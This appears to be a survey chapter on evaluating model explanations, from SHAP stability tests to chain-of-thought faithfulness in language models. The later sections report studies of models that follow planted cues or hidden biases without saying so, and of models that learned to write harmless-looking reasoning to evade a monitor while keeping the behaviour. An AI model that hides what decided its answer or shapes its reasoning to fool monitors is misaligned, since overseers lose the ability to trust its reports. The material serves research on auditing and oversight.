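*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom a model rejects with high confidence. In one run, SHAP's top three features were the credit amount, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another run, with the same model, applicant and decision, they were savings, the checking account and credit history.

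The researchers ran SHAP five times per case with 100 comparison cases, a common sample size in SHAP's official tutorials. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs for the same neural network ranked different features first 42.9% of the time. On two smaller datasets, the top feature was much more stable, ranking first in about 96–97% of runs.

Some measures can hide this problem. Hwang and colleagues also calculated the ordinary distance between the lists of scores, and almost none of the differences exceeded their threshold for random variation. But when several features have similar scores, tiny changes can reorder them, and most readers look at the order. A better measure for a ranked list is the share of top features that two runs have in common.

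A model's confidence in a prediction does not reliably indicate how stable the explanation will be. Explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions, but on the borrower dataset some models had less stable explanations for their confident predictions.

A stable explanation can also be inaccurate. Replacing SHAP's comparison cases with a few cluster averages made repeated runs on the borrower data much more alike, but it also changed what SHAP measured. For a decision tree, the top three features differed markedly from those calculated with the full data in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with ordinary random samples.

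The second kind of stability test changes the case slightly. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) made 20 slightly altered copies of each case and recorded the average and largest change in the explanation. The largest change is useful because a good average can hide one severe failure. Across 32 datasets, they found that better predictions did not always come with better explanations, so an accurate model still needs this test.

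Some instability is correct, because similar patients should sometimes get different explanations. If a model switches to coronary care when the ST-segment change passes 1 millimetre, the explanations for patients at 0.9 and 1.1 millimetres should differ. Stability alone also doesn't show that a method is accurate, since a method that gives every patient the same explanation is perfectly stable.

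Analysts should measure how much a method's explanations vary when it is rerun on the same data before attributing a difference to a change in the case or the data. Patel reran SHAP and LIME on unchanged data, then compared this noise with the effect of grouping ages into 3, 5 or 10 bands. Grouping changed SHAP's score for age by more than its noise in all six versions of the test. LIME's score, on its original scale, changed by more than its noise in only two, partly because LIME was noisier. In 45% to 94% of cases, SHAP's score for age changed substantially although the predicted class stayed the same. However, the ranking of features hardly changed, and the top three usually stayed the same. Grouping also changed the model's input, so part of the change in scores may reflect real changes in the model's output.

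### Agreement between methods

An analyst may feel more confident in the result if LIME and SHAP both rank the electrocardiogram first. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) examines how often such methods agree. Of the 25 data scientists interviewed for the study, 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction.

The researchers proposed six measures of agreement. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that both place in the same position. If one method ranks ST-segment change, age and chest pain as the top three features, and another ranks ST-segment change, chest pain and referring clinic, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 1/3. Other measures are based on whether a shared feature pushes the output in the same direction in both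 explanations.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on several kinds of model. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. The methods agreed more on which features were in the top five, but any two lists of five out of seven features must share at least three. For a model that classified news articles, most comparisons between two methods found that fewer than 10% of the top words held the same position in both rankings. For images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored patches, while two methods that score individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

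Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the practitioners used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Two post-hoc explanations can disagree without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that when two methods calculate different quantities, the question of which is correct usually has no answer. Suppose a model's output for coronary care rises steadily with age, and a patient is exactly of average age. LIME reports a positive slope for age. SHAP gives age a score of zero, because this patient's age does not move the output away from the average.

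Before treating a disagreement between two explanation methods as a warning, an analyst should check that both explain the same output, use the same comparison cases and treat missing inputs alike. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to differences in how methods handle related features and interactions between features. It then looks for groups of cases where the methods agree.

Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence of accuracy, because the methods can share a flaw. LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial cases, so a model that behaves oddly on such cases can make both explanations wrong. Developers can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the goals of training, so an auditor could not treat agreement about such a model as independent confirmation.

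A related check compares models instead of methods. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that models that make the same predictions can have different SHAP scores. Two models can reach the same answer from different inputs, so the difference need not be a fault in SHAP. But a company still has to produce new explanations when it replaces a model, even if no recommendation changes.

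### Randomizing the model

An explanation should depend on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a way to test this for image classifiers, using methods that highlight the pixels behind a prediction:

1. Explain a set of cases with the trained model.
2. Replace the model's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer.
3. Explain the same cases again.
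4. Compare the two sets of explanations.

One test replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and compares the explanations before and after. If they hardly change, they reflect the cases rather than the model. If an explanation of the hospital's network still put the electrocardiogram first after the weights became random, it would be worthless as an account of the network, even if it looked sensible to a cardiologist. A second version shuffles the labels in the training data, retrains the model and compares the explanations.

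*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, whose explanations in the original study seemed not to depend on the model. Two follow-up papers questioned how much this result proved. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on tasks designed to remove other influences, such as images of several objects where only one determines the label, and guided backpropagation passed. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that the original study ignored whether a score was positive or negative, which could make different explanations look alike. Both papers accept that a useful explanation must depend on the model.

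Passing the randomization test proves little about an explanation method. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. A method that returned random numbers would pass, because its results change on every run. The analyst should therefore check that the change after randomization is larger than the method's usual variation between runs.

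### Changing the inputs named

The most direct test is to change the inputs that an explanation names and run the model again. Testing a counterfactual explanation takes a single run. If the explanation is "with a normal electrocardiogram, the recommendation would have been a regular bed", the analyst enters a normal electrocardiogram and checks whether the model recommends a regular bed.

For attributions, researchers usually calculate deletion and insertion scores. A deletion test replaces the inputs one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracks how quickly the model's output falls. An insertion test starts with every input replaced and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly in the deletion test and rise quickly in the insertion test.

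These scores can point to the wrong input when the model recommends an action. In the example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, replacing *A*₃ lowers the score more than replacing either of the other features, but the decision stays the same. A ranking that puts *A*₃ first would still pass a deletion test. For recommendations, the analyst should also record when the action changes and what it changes to.

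The results also depend on the replacement values. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a study in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the values used. Replacing inputs can create cases unlike any in the training data, and the output may then fall because the case is strange rather than because information was lost. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) used random numbers as replacements and found that SHAP's average insertion score was worse than that of a random ranking. That could be a failure of SHAP, the test or both.

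Researchers can also design an explanation method to score well on a particular test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimizes attributions directly for insertion and deletion scores. It evaluates them with two kinds of replacement for removed features because the choice of replacement affects the scores. High scores are weaker evidence of faithfulness if the method was designed to achieve them.

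A safer approach is to first test the method on a model whose workings are known. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides hand-built models for this purpose and checks whether attribution methods describe them correctly. An analyst at the hospital could write a small model that uses only the electrocardiogram, then see whether the chosen method attributes any of the model's output to the referring clinic. Failing this test is a good reason to choose another method, though passing it does not guarantee that the method will work on a large model.

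### How much an explanation can reveal

All five tests check explanations of a particular model. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) asks more generally what someone can learn about a model from one output and one explanation of it.

Suppose a patient knows that the hospital's model gave her a score of 0.6, and she has some idea of what kind of model it is. Günther and colleagues define three sets of functions:

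- 𝓕 contains every function the model could be, given what she already knows.
- 𝓕_predict contains the functions in 𝓕 that also give her a score of 0.6.
- 𝓕_explain contains the functions in 𝓕_predict for which the explanation she received would also be correct.

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one function, so that 𝓕_explain is smaller than 𝓕_predict. "You scored 0.6 because the model gave you 0.6" is accurate but trivial. So is any explanation written without looking at the model.

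Ruling out a few functions may still reveal almost nothing about how the model treats other cases. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set:

*R*ₙ(𝓕_explain) < *R*ₙ(𝓕_predict)

Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can match random noise. Draw *n* cases at random and toss a coin for each, writing +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Find the function in the set whose outputs match the tosses best, and record how good the match is. The complexity is the average over many draws and tosses:

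*R*ₙ(𝓕) = average of the highest value of (1/*n*) × Σ *σ*ᵢ*f*(*x*ᵢ) for any *f* in 𝓕

Here *σ*ᵢ is the coin toss for case *x*ᵢ. With two cases and functions that output either +1 or −1, a set that contains a function for every pattern of outputs has a complexity of 1, because one of its functions matches both tosses however they land. A set that contains only "always +1" and "always −1" has a complexity of 0.5, because one function matches both tosses when they are the same, but each function matches one and misses the other when they differ, which averages to zero. A set with a single function has a complexity of 0, because its matches and mismatches cancel out over many tosses.

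A high value means that the set still includes functions that behave in almost any way on other cases. An informative explanation has to narrow that range of behaviour.

Günther and colleagues proved that when the model could be arbitrarily complex, common explanations do not reduce how well the functions consistent with them can match random coin tosses. A gradient explanation, for example, gives the slope of the function at the patient's own data. Any smooth function that matches the tosses can be bent in a tiny region around the patient until it has that slope. Randomly drawn cases will almost never fall in that region, so the function still matches the tosses just as well. Knowing the slope therefore rules out some functions without reducing how well the rest can match the tosses.

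SHAP uses much more of the data, but a similar argument applies to decision trees of unlimited depth. A patient's SHAP scores depend only on the tree's overall average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with hers. A deep enough tree can match the coin tosses with tiny branches that avoid all such cases, leaving the rest of the tree free to produce the required scores. An ordinary counterfactual adds only one more case, which a sufficiently complex function can always match.

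The table shows where each type of explanation fails and what makes it informative. An anchor is a rule such as "patients over 60 with chest pain go to coronary care". Its precision is the share of the cases it covers that get the same decision.

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials; nearly linear functions with tiny, steep ripples | Linear functions with bounded coefficients; functions whose slope is bounded and cannot change too fast; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
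| SHAP | Decision trees of unlimited depth; sums of such trees with one feature each | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Decision trees of unlimited depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | – | Even trees of unlimited depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Trees of unlimited depth; all continuous or differentiable functions | Trees up to a fixed depth; functions with a bounded slope, if the score of the changed case is also given |
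| Closest possible counterfactual | – | All the classes in the row above |

For SHAP, anchors and ordinary counterfactuals on trees of fixed depth, the proofs also require *n* to be large enough. Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximate gradient rather than analysing it separately, and they expect many of the negative results to extend to such methods.

Bounding the model's slope is enough for counterfactual explanations, but gradient explanations also need a limit on how quickly the slope changes. No single kind of simplicity suits every explanation method. For example, a decision tree with three levels is simple, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient explanation of it is uninformative.

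A provider can also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing local stability. For gradients, the provider states a radius *r* and a limit *δ*, and guarantees that the explanations for any two cases within *r* of the patient differ by at most *δ* times the distance between the cases. With this guarantee, gradient explanations are informative for all differentiable functions with a bounded slope, whereas gradients alone are not. The guarantee covers a whole region, so randomly drawn cases can fall inside it. The closest possible counterfactual is informative for the same reason. If it is 5 units away, every case less than 5 units away must get the original decision. However, most software only searches for a nearby counterfactual and cannot guarantee that it is the closest.

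### What the theorem leaves out

The result concerns what a recipient can conclude from an explanation without knowing whether the neural network is simple. A particular network may be quite smooth, but the recipient could not tell that from the explanation alone. The result does not rule out useful explanations of neural networks.

The definition also doesn't measure how informative an explanation is, so an explanation that barely reduces the complexity counts as informative, although it may have no practical use. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this, using the example of gradient explanations, which become less useful as the slope is allowed to change faster. They cannot say at what point these explanations stop being useful.

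A more serious objection is that some people only want to know about their own case. A loan applicant can still learn one fact from a counterfactual that is uninformative under the definition, namely that the model would have approved the loan with exactly these changes. Günther and colleagues reply that explanation methods already probe the model's behaviour on other cases, and that nobody can judge a method by considering each explanation entirely on its own.

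Günther, Szabados and colleagues give a stronger reply in their follow-up paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026). They describe a 32-year-old loan applicant with $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she would get the loan if she had $14,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will have $14,000 at 34, but the counterfactual covers only a 32-year-old with that amount. She therefore assumes that being two years older won't hurt her application, and also that having more than $14,000 won't. A complex model could violate both assumptions.

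The paper proves that a counterfactual becomes informative if it stays valid within a stated region around the changed case, or if the same change works for everyone in a region around the original case. A guarantee that more savings never hurt is not enough alone. SHAP scores become informative if they stay nearly constant within a region that contains some share of real cases.

The researchers propose that providers state these limits on an "explanation card". One example, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to save 100 marks. According to the card, this advice remains valid with higher savings as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, but a change of job or in the number of dependants might alter the decision.

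A card for SHAP can prevent another common mistake, which is to read a feature's SHAP scores as a description of how that feature affects the prediction. In one example, a heart-disease model's SHAP scores for age were higher among older patients, which suggests that the predicted risk rises with age. But increasing one patient's age and leaving everything else alone lowered the predicted risk, because the scores of other features can also depend on age. The card shows how much the prediction can change when age alone changes. If that range is too wide, the doctor knows not to read the SHAP plot this way.

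The mathematical definition of informativeness also does not require that a reader be able to extract the information from an explanation. Günther and colleagues therefore regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient.

### Explanations that the provider manipulates

The tests so far assume that the provider wants an accurate explanation, but a company accused of discrimination may not. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a provider could build a model that decided purely by race or gender while LIME and SHAP attributed its decisions to harmless features.

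*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) later showed that a vendor could also make a protected feature seem less important in an audit by choosing a particular encoding of the data. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tested whether measures of explanation quality could detect manipulated explanations like those of Slack and colleagues. A common measure based on changing the inputs missed some of them, while the paper's own measure, AXE, always gave the correct explanation a better score. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) presents an explanation method that resisted the attacks it was tested against. These results are encouraging, but they cover known attacks, and a provider could develop new ones.

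A provider can also mislead people without altering the model or the method, because a decision often has many correct counterfactuals. Hinns and colleagues describe a woman who is refused a loan. The lender tells her, correctly, that she would have been accepted if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. She would also have been accepted if she had been a man. The lender withholds this explanation, even though it had said that it preferred explanations with fewer changes.

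Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking as giving an explanation that does not rank first under the provider's own criterion. This is hard to prove because the provider can choose the criterion afterwards. In another of their examples, a woman of 30 earns €25,000 in a temporary job:

| Counterfactual | Features changed | Distance from her case |
|---|---|---|
| Earn €28,000 and be a man | 2 | 1.044 |
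| Earn €26,000, have a permanent job and be 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

The counterfactual that reveals discrimination ranks higher by number of changes, but the harmless one ranks higher by distance. Both criteria are standard, so a lender could pick whichever criterion hides the role of gender.

The researchers tested whether auditors with different levels of access could detect cherry-picking. Even auditors with full access to the procedure had very limited ability to detect it, because ordinary variation between counterfactuals was often larger than the effect of cherry-picking. The researchers recommend focusing on prevention. For example, a regulator could require the lender to fix the method, the criterion and the random seed before any applications arrive, and to keep records that let others reproduce each explanation.

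An auditor with access to the model doesn't have to rely on the lender's explanations. In the first example, the auditor would have found the problem by changing only the applicant's gender and running the model again. In the second, the auditor would have to compare the results for a woman and a man who both earn €28,000.

### Using explanations for debugging

Critics conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for important decisions. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is only challenging an approximation of the model. He also considers an explanation that varies arbitrarily between similar cases worse than no explanation, because it gives a false impression of transparency. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine current methods being appropriate for audits or high-risk uses without additional guarantees.

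Other papers defend a more limited role for explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats them as signals for developers to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also discusses debugging as a legitimate use, provided the explanation depends on the model.

Günther and colleagues reply that their theorem applies to honest developers too. A developer who looks only at an output and its explanation learns no more than an outsider with the same prior knowledge. But a developer can usually run the model again. If SHAP ranks the referring clinic first for a patient, the developer can change the clinic's name in 500 stored cases and count how many recommendations change. The evidence then comes from those 500 runs, and the developer has used SHAP only to choose what to test.

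This defence works best when an explanation raises a suspicion. A false alarm takes the developer a few hours to check, but if SHAP fails to flag the clinic, nobody may think to run the experiment. A developer should therefore directly test important inputs, such as gender, race and referring clinic, even when every explanation gives them a score near zero.

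## Whether a language model's stated reasoning counts as its decision steps

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Asked about a loan, it might write that the applicant's debts take up 45% of her income, that this is too high, and that the bank should refuse. The model may have reached the refusal in another way, even though the text looks like the log of a heuristic.

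Most language models generate text one small piece at a time, and everything written so far is part of the input for the next piece. Reasoning written before the answer is therefore an input to it, which is the main argument for treating that reasoning as a built-in explanation. The argument is strongest for hard problems, where a model may be unable to reach the answer without intermediate steps.

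However, the original question is still an input when the model produces its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes a path from the question to the answer that goes through the reasoning from a shortcut that bypasses it. If the model uses the shortcut, the text can leave out whatever decided the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that language models carry out many computations in parallel, so a single sequence of sentences usually captures only some of them.

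Barez and colleagues consider a chain of thought faithful only if its steps affect the answer, the answer depends on it, and it discloses every important factor. They also want the reasoning to be sound, though they accept that a chain of thought can faithfully describe bad reasoning. Many researchers skip these checks. Of 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chains of thought, 21.7% relied on the text as an account of the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

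### Adding a cue

The most common test checks whether the reasoning mentions something known to have swayed the answer:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the answer the cue suggested.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues used this approach, reordering multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by up to 36%, and the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

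Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, used six kinds of cue to test models trained to reason at length. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

Young then ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights, the newest from early 2026. The cues always pointed to a wrong answer, and they swayed the models in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue. The rate of acknowledgment averaged 69.7% and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It had little relation to model size but varied with the cue:

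| Cue | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

These figures depend heavily on the judge. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave an average of 82.6%. It gave 97.3% for the professor's opinion because a keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the reasoning then credits the answer to something else. For DeepSeek-R1, Young reports 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues report 39%. Young suggests that more explicit cues, a different judging standard and possible updates to the model explain the gap, so the higher figure is not evidence that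 models have become more faithful.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" Some systematically answered yes to both or no to both, giving a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13% for one production model but was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

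Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a cue makes an explanation incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. When they replaced all the text of reasoning that had failed the cue test with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so some of the text had mattered. They also found that an unmentioned cue can affect the answer partly through the reasoning, for example by changing which evidence the model writes about.

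With the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled responses to a question mentioned it was close to 90% for one small model, but below 50% for two others. The 90% figure is weaker support than it seems, because if only one response in ten mentions a cue, the chance that at least one of 16 does is about 81%. A loan applicant receives a single explanation, which may omit the real reason even if another sample would have named it.

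### Hiring, lending and admissions

Quiz questions have correct answers, whereas a recommended action often rests on a judgment. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models that decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students. Their method looks for influential facts that the reasoning does not cite:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes facts that might matter, such as religion or writing style.
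2. For each fact, it writes two versions of an application that differ only in that fact.
3. The model under test decides on both versions.
4. The researchers count the applications approved only in one version and those approved only in the other. If the fact has no influence, the two counts should be similar.
5. They check how often the reasoning cites the fact when the two decisions differ. If it does so in more than 30% of these cases, they no longer count the fact as hidden.

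Hidden facts shifted approval rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women without citing gender. Two models approved more loans when the application was written formally.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

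An effect of this size leaves most decisions unchanged, so the stated financial reasons may still account for most of them. But an applicant can't tell from the text whether her decision is an exception.

The method can only find facts that the first model proposes, and rewriting an application may change more than the intended fact. When the researchers planted 40 secret biases in a model, they detected 34. The method can also miss a bias when a model mentions a fact only to dismiss it, because even a dismissal counts as citing the fact. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned race or gender, and in loan decisions it sometimes did this only to say that the trait was irrelevant.

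A bank can test the stated reasoning for a single decision as it would any post-hoc explanation, by changing the factor given as decisive and running the model again. *Position* (2026) describes a test of this kind. If the stated reason for refusing a loan is that debts take up 45% of income, but the model still refuses at 20%, that reason was not enough to explain the refusal.

### Changing the written steps

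In another group of tests, an analyst keeps the question the same and edits the reasoning by deleting steps, inserting an error or paraphrasing the text. If deleting a step or reversing its meaning doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that step. Paraphrasing preserves the meaning, so if it changes the answer, the answer may depend on details of the wording that a reader would not notice.

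In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted an error into one step of the model's stated reasoning, cut off everything after it, and made the model continue from there. They used only questions the model had originally answered correctly. The table shows how often the error led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer.

| Task | Model's usual accuracy | Wrong answers after the error |
|---|---|---|
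| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The errors in the school mathematics problems were wrong numbers or operations, while the other errors were misleading statements, so Jia and Mu also swapped the two kinds. Misleading statements caused wrong answers in 6.5% of the school problems, and numerical errors caused wrong answers in 64.5% of harder arithmetic problems. The difficulty of the problem therefore mattered much more than the kind of error.

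When a model answers correctly after an error in its written reasoning, it may have ignored the faulty step, which suggests that the text did not affect the answer, or it may have read the step and detected the mistake. It is hard to tell which happened. The share of recoveries classified as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the judge. Barez and colleagues also point out that edited reasoning, like altered inputs, may differ from anything the model would normally encounter.

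If the pattern holds for recommendations, the written steps matter least in routine cases, which are often the majority. But Jia and Mu tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved recommending an action.

### Answers settled early

A model may also settle on an answer before its written reasoning shows it. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They stopped the reasoning at different points and tried to predict the final answer by asking the model to answer immediately, by using a small trained classifier to read the answer from the network's internal activity, and by having another language model read the text so far.

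On general-knowledge questions, the first two methods were highly accurate from the start, while the reader of the text was not accurate until much later. On graduate-level science questions, all three improved at about the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, so the model seemed to be using the reasoning to reach its answer. The difference between the two sets of questions was smaller for GPT-OSS. Stopping as soon as the classifier was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the general-knowledge questions and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

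The text the model writes after reaching an answer resembles a post-hoc explanation, since the model continues to present arguments for that answer. But some of the hesitation was genuine, because changes of mind in the text appeared almost only in responses where the classifier's prediction also shifted considerably.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts off the reasoning after each step and asks for an answer, to find the step at which the answer becomes fixed. A text with 20 steps needs up to 21 runs, so the paper also trains a classifier to find that step with less computation.

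An analyst can switch off the reasoning in some models. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) did this with four models that judged the reliability of sources. The models trusted sources with impossible statistics almost as much as those with valid ones, with or without reasoning, so the written steps had neither caused the error nor corrected it.

### The explanation given afterwards

Many recent models produce two texts, a long chain of reasoning and a shorter answer for the user. The shorter text may include an explanation of its own. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both texts for words related to the cue in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading one:

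| Where the cue's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the cue in none of its 819 answers, although its reasoning mentioned it 93% of the time. The true share is probably lower than 93%, because the keywords used to detect mentions included common words such as "source" and "evaluation", which a long text may contain by chance. Even so, an organization that stores only the answer loses much of the evidence about why the model gave it.

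In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe other mismatches. A model may reach one conclusion in its reasoning and give a different answer, or make an undisclosed guess and then present a careful derivation. These inconsistencies became more common when the researchers told models to skip their reasoning or keep it short, so a company that does this to save money may get less reliable explanations.

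### Free reasoning, written rules and solvers

The tests above concern free reasoning, in which the model chooses its own steps. An organization can also give the model a written rule to follow or have it pass the decision to a program.

| Arrangement | What makes the decision | What the record covers |
|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | The language model | Text that may have influenced the decision |
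| Written rule in the prompt | The language model, under instructions | The model's own account of applying the rule |
| Solver or rule in code | The program | Every step from the program's input to its output |

Suppose a hospital puts the Michigan heart tree in the prompt and tells the model to follow it. The model writes "ST-segment change: yes" and recommends the coronary care unit. The text has the same form as the tree's log, but the model could have decided for another reason and filled in the answers to match. Barez and colleagues cite a study that found a similar mismatch in arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using stored patterns for numbers of roughly that size, but when asked how it had done so, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits.

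The hospital can check such a model by running the tree in ordinary code on the answers the model wrote down. If the recommendations differ, the model did not follow the tree. If they agree, the hospital still has to check the answers, because a model can follow every branch correctly and still distort an answer to reach a particular result. The hospital can test for this by adding a fact that the tree never uses, such as a senior doctor's preference, and seeing whether the model's reading of the same electrocardiogram changes.

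Once the rule exists in code, it is safer to make the decision by running the code. Young describes Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a program, for example in Python, and a separate solver runs it. The solver's log is a built-in explanation of every step from the program to the result.

The solver's log doesn't cover the language model's translation of a request into constraints. Suppose a manager writes that no nurse should work more than four nights in a row, and the model turns this into a limit of four nights a week. The solver may then find the best roster for the wrong problem, and every line of its log will be correct. The explanation should therefore show the manager's sentence beside the constraint. The system should also show the solver's result directly, because a language model that rewrites it could change it or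 add reasons the solver never used.

This arrangement works only for decisions that someone can express as a program. A solver can assign nurses to shifts, but a language model may still have to judge whether a nurse's letter describes a serious reason to avoid night work. That judgment needs the same tests as free reasoning.

### Language models with readable intermediate variables

Developers can try to train models whose explanations are tied to their outputs, instead of testing the explanations afterwards. But rewarding reasoning for looking good is risky. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers penalized reasoning that a monitor found suspicious, and the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing the same behaviour.

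Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, changed the network instead. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, has a layer of named concepts just before the output. A second, unnamed part of the layer holds information that the named concepts do not capture. To train the model, they built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used software to label over a trillion tokens of text with them.

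The score for each possible next word is the exact sum of the contributions from the concepts and the unnamed part. The difference between the scores for "approve" and "refuse" can therefore be split up in the same way. Here is an invented example:

| Contribution | Effect on the score for "approve" minus "refuse" |
|---|---|
| Concept: high debt | −1.2 |
| Concept: steady income | +0.9 |
| Unnamed part | +0.8 |
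| Total | +0.5 |

The model scores "approve" higher, but the named concepts alone would have put "refuse" ahead by 0.3. An explanation that listed only those concepts would omit the unnamed part, which changed the result. Anyone using such a model should report the size of the unnamed part for every recommendation.

An auditor can also use the concepts as controls, suppressing one to see whether the recommendation changes, without retraining the model. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. In tests with larger training runs, the penalty for adding the concepts did not grow, and the concepts became more accurate.

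Another approach constrains the whole network. Barez and colleagues describe how Gao and colleagues (2026) trained language models with most connections set to zero, which made it easier to find the small circuits behind particular behaviours. But to match ordinary models, such networks would have to be much larger, which is currently impractical. Steerling-8B mostly avoids this problem because its concepts sit in one layer near the end.

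That also limits what its explanations cover. The sum is exact from the concept layer to the next word, but an ordinary neural network still computes the activation of "high debt". The concept might respond partly to the applicant's postcode, despite its name. And if the model writes several paragraphs of reasoning before the word "refuse", the concepts active at that word may largely reflect those paragraphs. To find out why the model wrote them, an auditor would have to trace the earlier words as well.

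## How to replace a learned model with a readable procedure

Suppose an analyst fits a short decision tree to the recommendations of the hospital's neural network. While the hospital uses the network to decide which patients go to coronary care, the tree is a surrogate, and its branches are an approximate post-hoc explanation. If the hospital replaces the network with the tree, the same branches become a built-in explanation, because they are now the steps that produce the recommendation.

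Once the tree replaces the network, any disagreement between them about a patient means that the tree makes a different decision, which may be better or worse, rather than misdescribing the network's decision. The hospital can't be certain from the network's test results how well the tree performs, so it has to test the tree itself. It also still needs to justify the tree's rules. If a doctor asks why the tree splits at 1 millimetre of ST-segment change, the only answer may be that the network behaved that way.

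A developer can obtain a readable procedure by imitating a learned model, by computing the procedure from records of past decisions, or by having a computer search through possible programs.

### Imitating a learned policy

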